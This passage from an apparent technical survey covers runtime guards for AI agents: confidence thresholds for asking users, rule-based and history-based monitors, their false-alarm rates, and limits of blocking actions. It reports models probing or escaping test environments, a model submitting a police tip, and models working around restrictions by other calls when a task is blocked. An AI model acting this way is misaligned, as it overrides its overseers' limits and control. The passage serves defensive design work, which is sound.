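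Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one. Both exceed the cut-off of 0.2, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had mentioned plastic, the probabilities might have been 0.95 and 0.03, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

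KnowNo guarantees, on average, a success rate chosen by the designer, without requiring the model's probabilities to be calibrated. The guarantee assumes that situations are like those in the examples and that the person answers correctly. KnowNo can provide it because it turns an open-ended action into a choice from a short list.

AgentSpec prompts the user based on the kind of action, not the model's confidence. In the $100 transfer example, its rule catches a payment to a colleague called Bob when the user meant their son, also called Bob. It misses a payment to the son when the user meant the colleague, because the rule doesn't prompt for payments to family. KnowNo would prompt the user in both cases if the model gave both Bobs a fair probability, but not if the model was confidently wrong. Combining the two kinds of check could be useful.

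Some guards involve a person only after stopping the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The police tip would probably not have triggered it, since the model's task was to use web pages.

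How sure an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on the cost of the question. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is right, $l$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. If the person always catches a mistake, asking is better than acting whenever

$$(1-p)\,l > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{l}$$

If an interruption costs the equivalent of 50 cents, the agent should ask before making a $100 payment unless it is at least 99.5% sure. For a $5 payment, the threshold is 90%. No estimate of a language model's confidence is reliable to half a percentage point, so the practical rule for large irreversible actions is to ask every time. Confidence estimates are more useful for the many smaller actions, where a rough number is enough.

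Users also approve actions they shouldn't. If the user approves half of the wrong payments, asking prevents only half as much loss, and the threshold for the $100 payment drops to 99%. A user who has already approved fifty harmless requests that day is likely to miss more wrong ones.

### Missed dangers and needless interruptions

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare unsafe runs are. ShieldAgent has a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, and if half of its test runs were unsafe, its accuracy implies that it caught about 87% of them. At these rates, if 10 in 1,000 runs were unsafe in ordinary use, ShieldAgent would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 48 safe runs, so about five in six alarms would be false. If only 1 in 1,000 runs were unsafe, about 98% of alarms would be false.

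The same caution applies to AgentSpec's programming test, where 17% of the flagged programs were harmless. Every instruction in that test was risky, whereas ordinary work contains far more harmless programs that the rules could flag by mistake.

Rules that use a run's history can detect more dangers, but they can also fire more often. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that the generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. If the agent asked the user a question each time a rule fired, the user would have to answer at least one in nearly a third of harmless tasks.

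One way to reduce interruptions is to check only irreversible actions closely. Jansen and colleagues got most of the benefit of a shield in their warehouse by covering a few crossings, and an agent's irreversible calls are a natural equivalent. The guard then has to recognise those calls, and general content filters are poorly suited to this. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), a typical filter judges a command that wipes a disk by the surrounding text rather than by whether it can be undone.

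Classifying tools in advance is more reliable when each tool does one thing. For example, calling a "send payment" tool is always irreversible. A command line or a browser can do almost anything, so the guard has to determine the effect of each call. On the police website, reading a page and submitting a tip were both ordinary uses of a browser.

### What carries over from the planners

Language-model agents can use the same basic arrangement, in which a separate program checks an action before it happens and an expert sets limits that the agent's own behaviour can't loosen. The break-even confidence calculation also applies unchanged wherever someone can name a good outcome and estimate its probability. It best suits narrow questions with a few possible answers, such as which Bob the user means, because engineers can compare the estimates with labelled cases.

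Learning rules from an agent's own decisions works less well for language-model agents. If such an agent submits the same kind of form 19 times in a month, a rule that XPOMCP fits to the majority of its decisions would permit that form, just as the rules learned from poor planners permitted risky samples until the expert set a minimum. The guards described here avoid this problem by taking their limits from experts, policy documents or labelled examples of danger rather than from the agent's choices. ProbGuard uses the agent's traces, but to predict what will happen rather than to decide what is acceptable.

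The planner work also depended on simulations that were easy to run many times. Rehearsing a real payment or police tip 1,000 times would require building a copy of the website first, and there is no optimal policy to show which decisions were wrong, as there was for the tiger problem. A typical guard also has no model of what its agent's actions do. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) points out that guards such as AgentSpec and Pro2Guard don't guarantee the effects of an action once it has run in an outside system.

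Blocking an action is also less effective for language-model agents. When a shield forbids the rover to sample a rock, no other action can sample it, so the planner takes the best remaining action. A language model can often reach the same result through a different call. According to Fortune, Anthropic's October report describes most of the behaviours it covers as cases where the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A shield for such an agent has to block an effect, such as money leaving an account. The most reliable place to do that is often the account itself, for instance with a spending limit that the agent has no permission to change.
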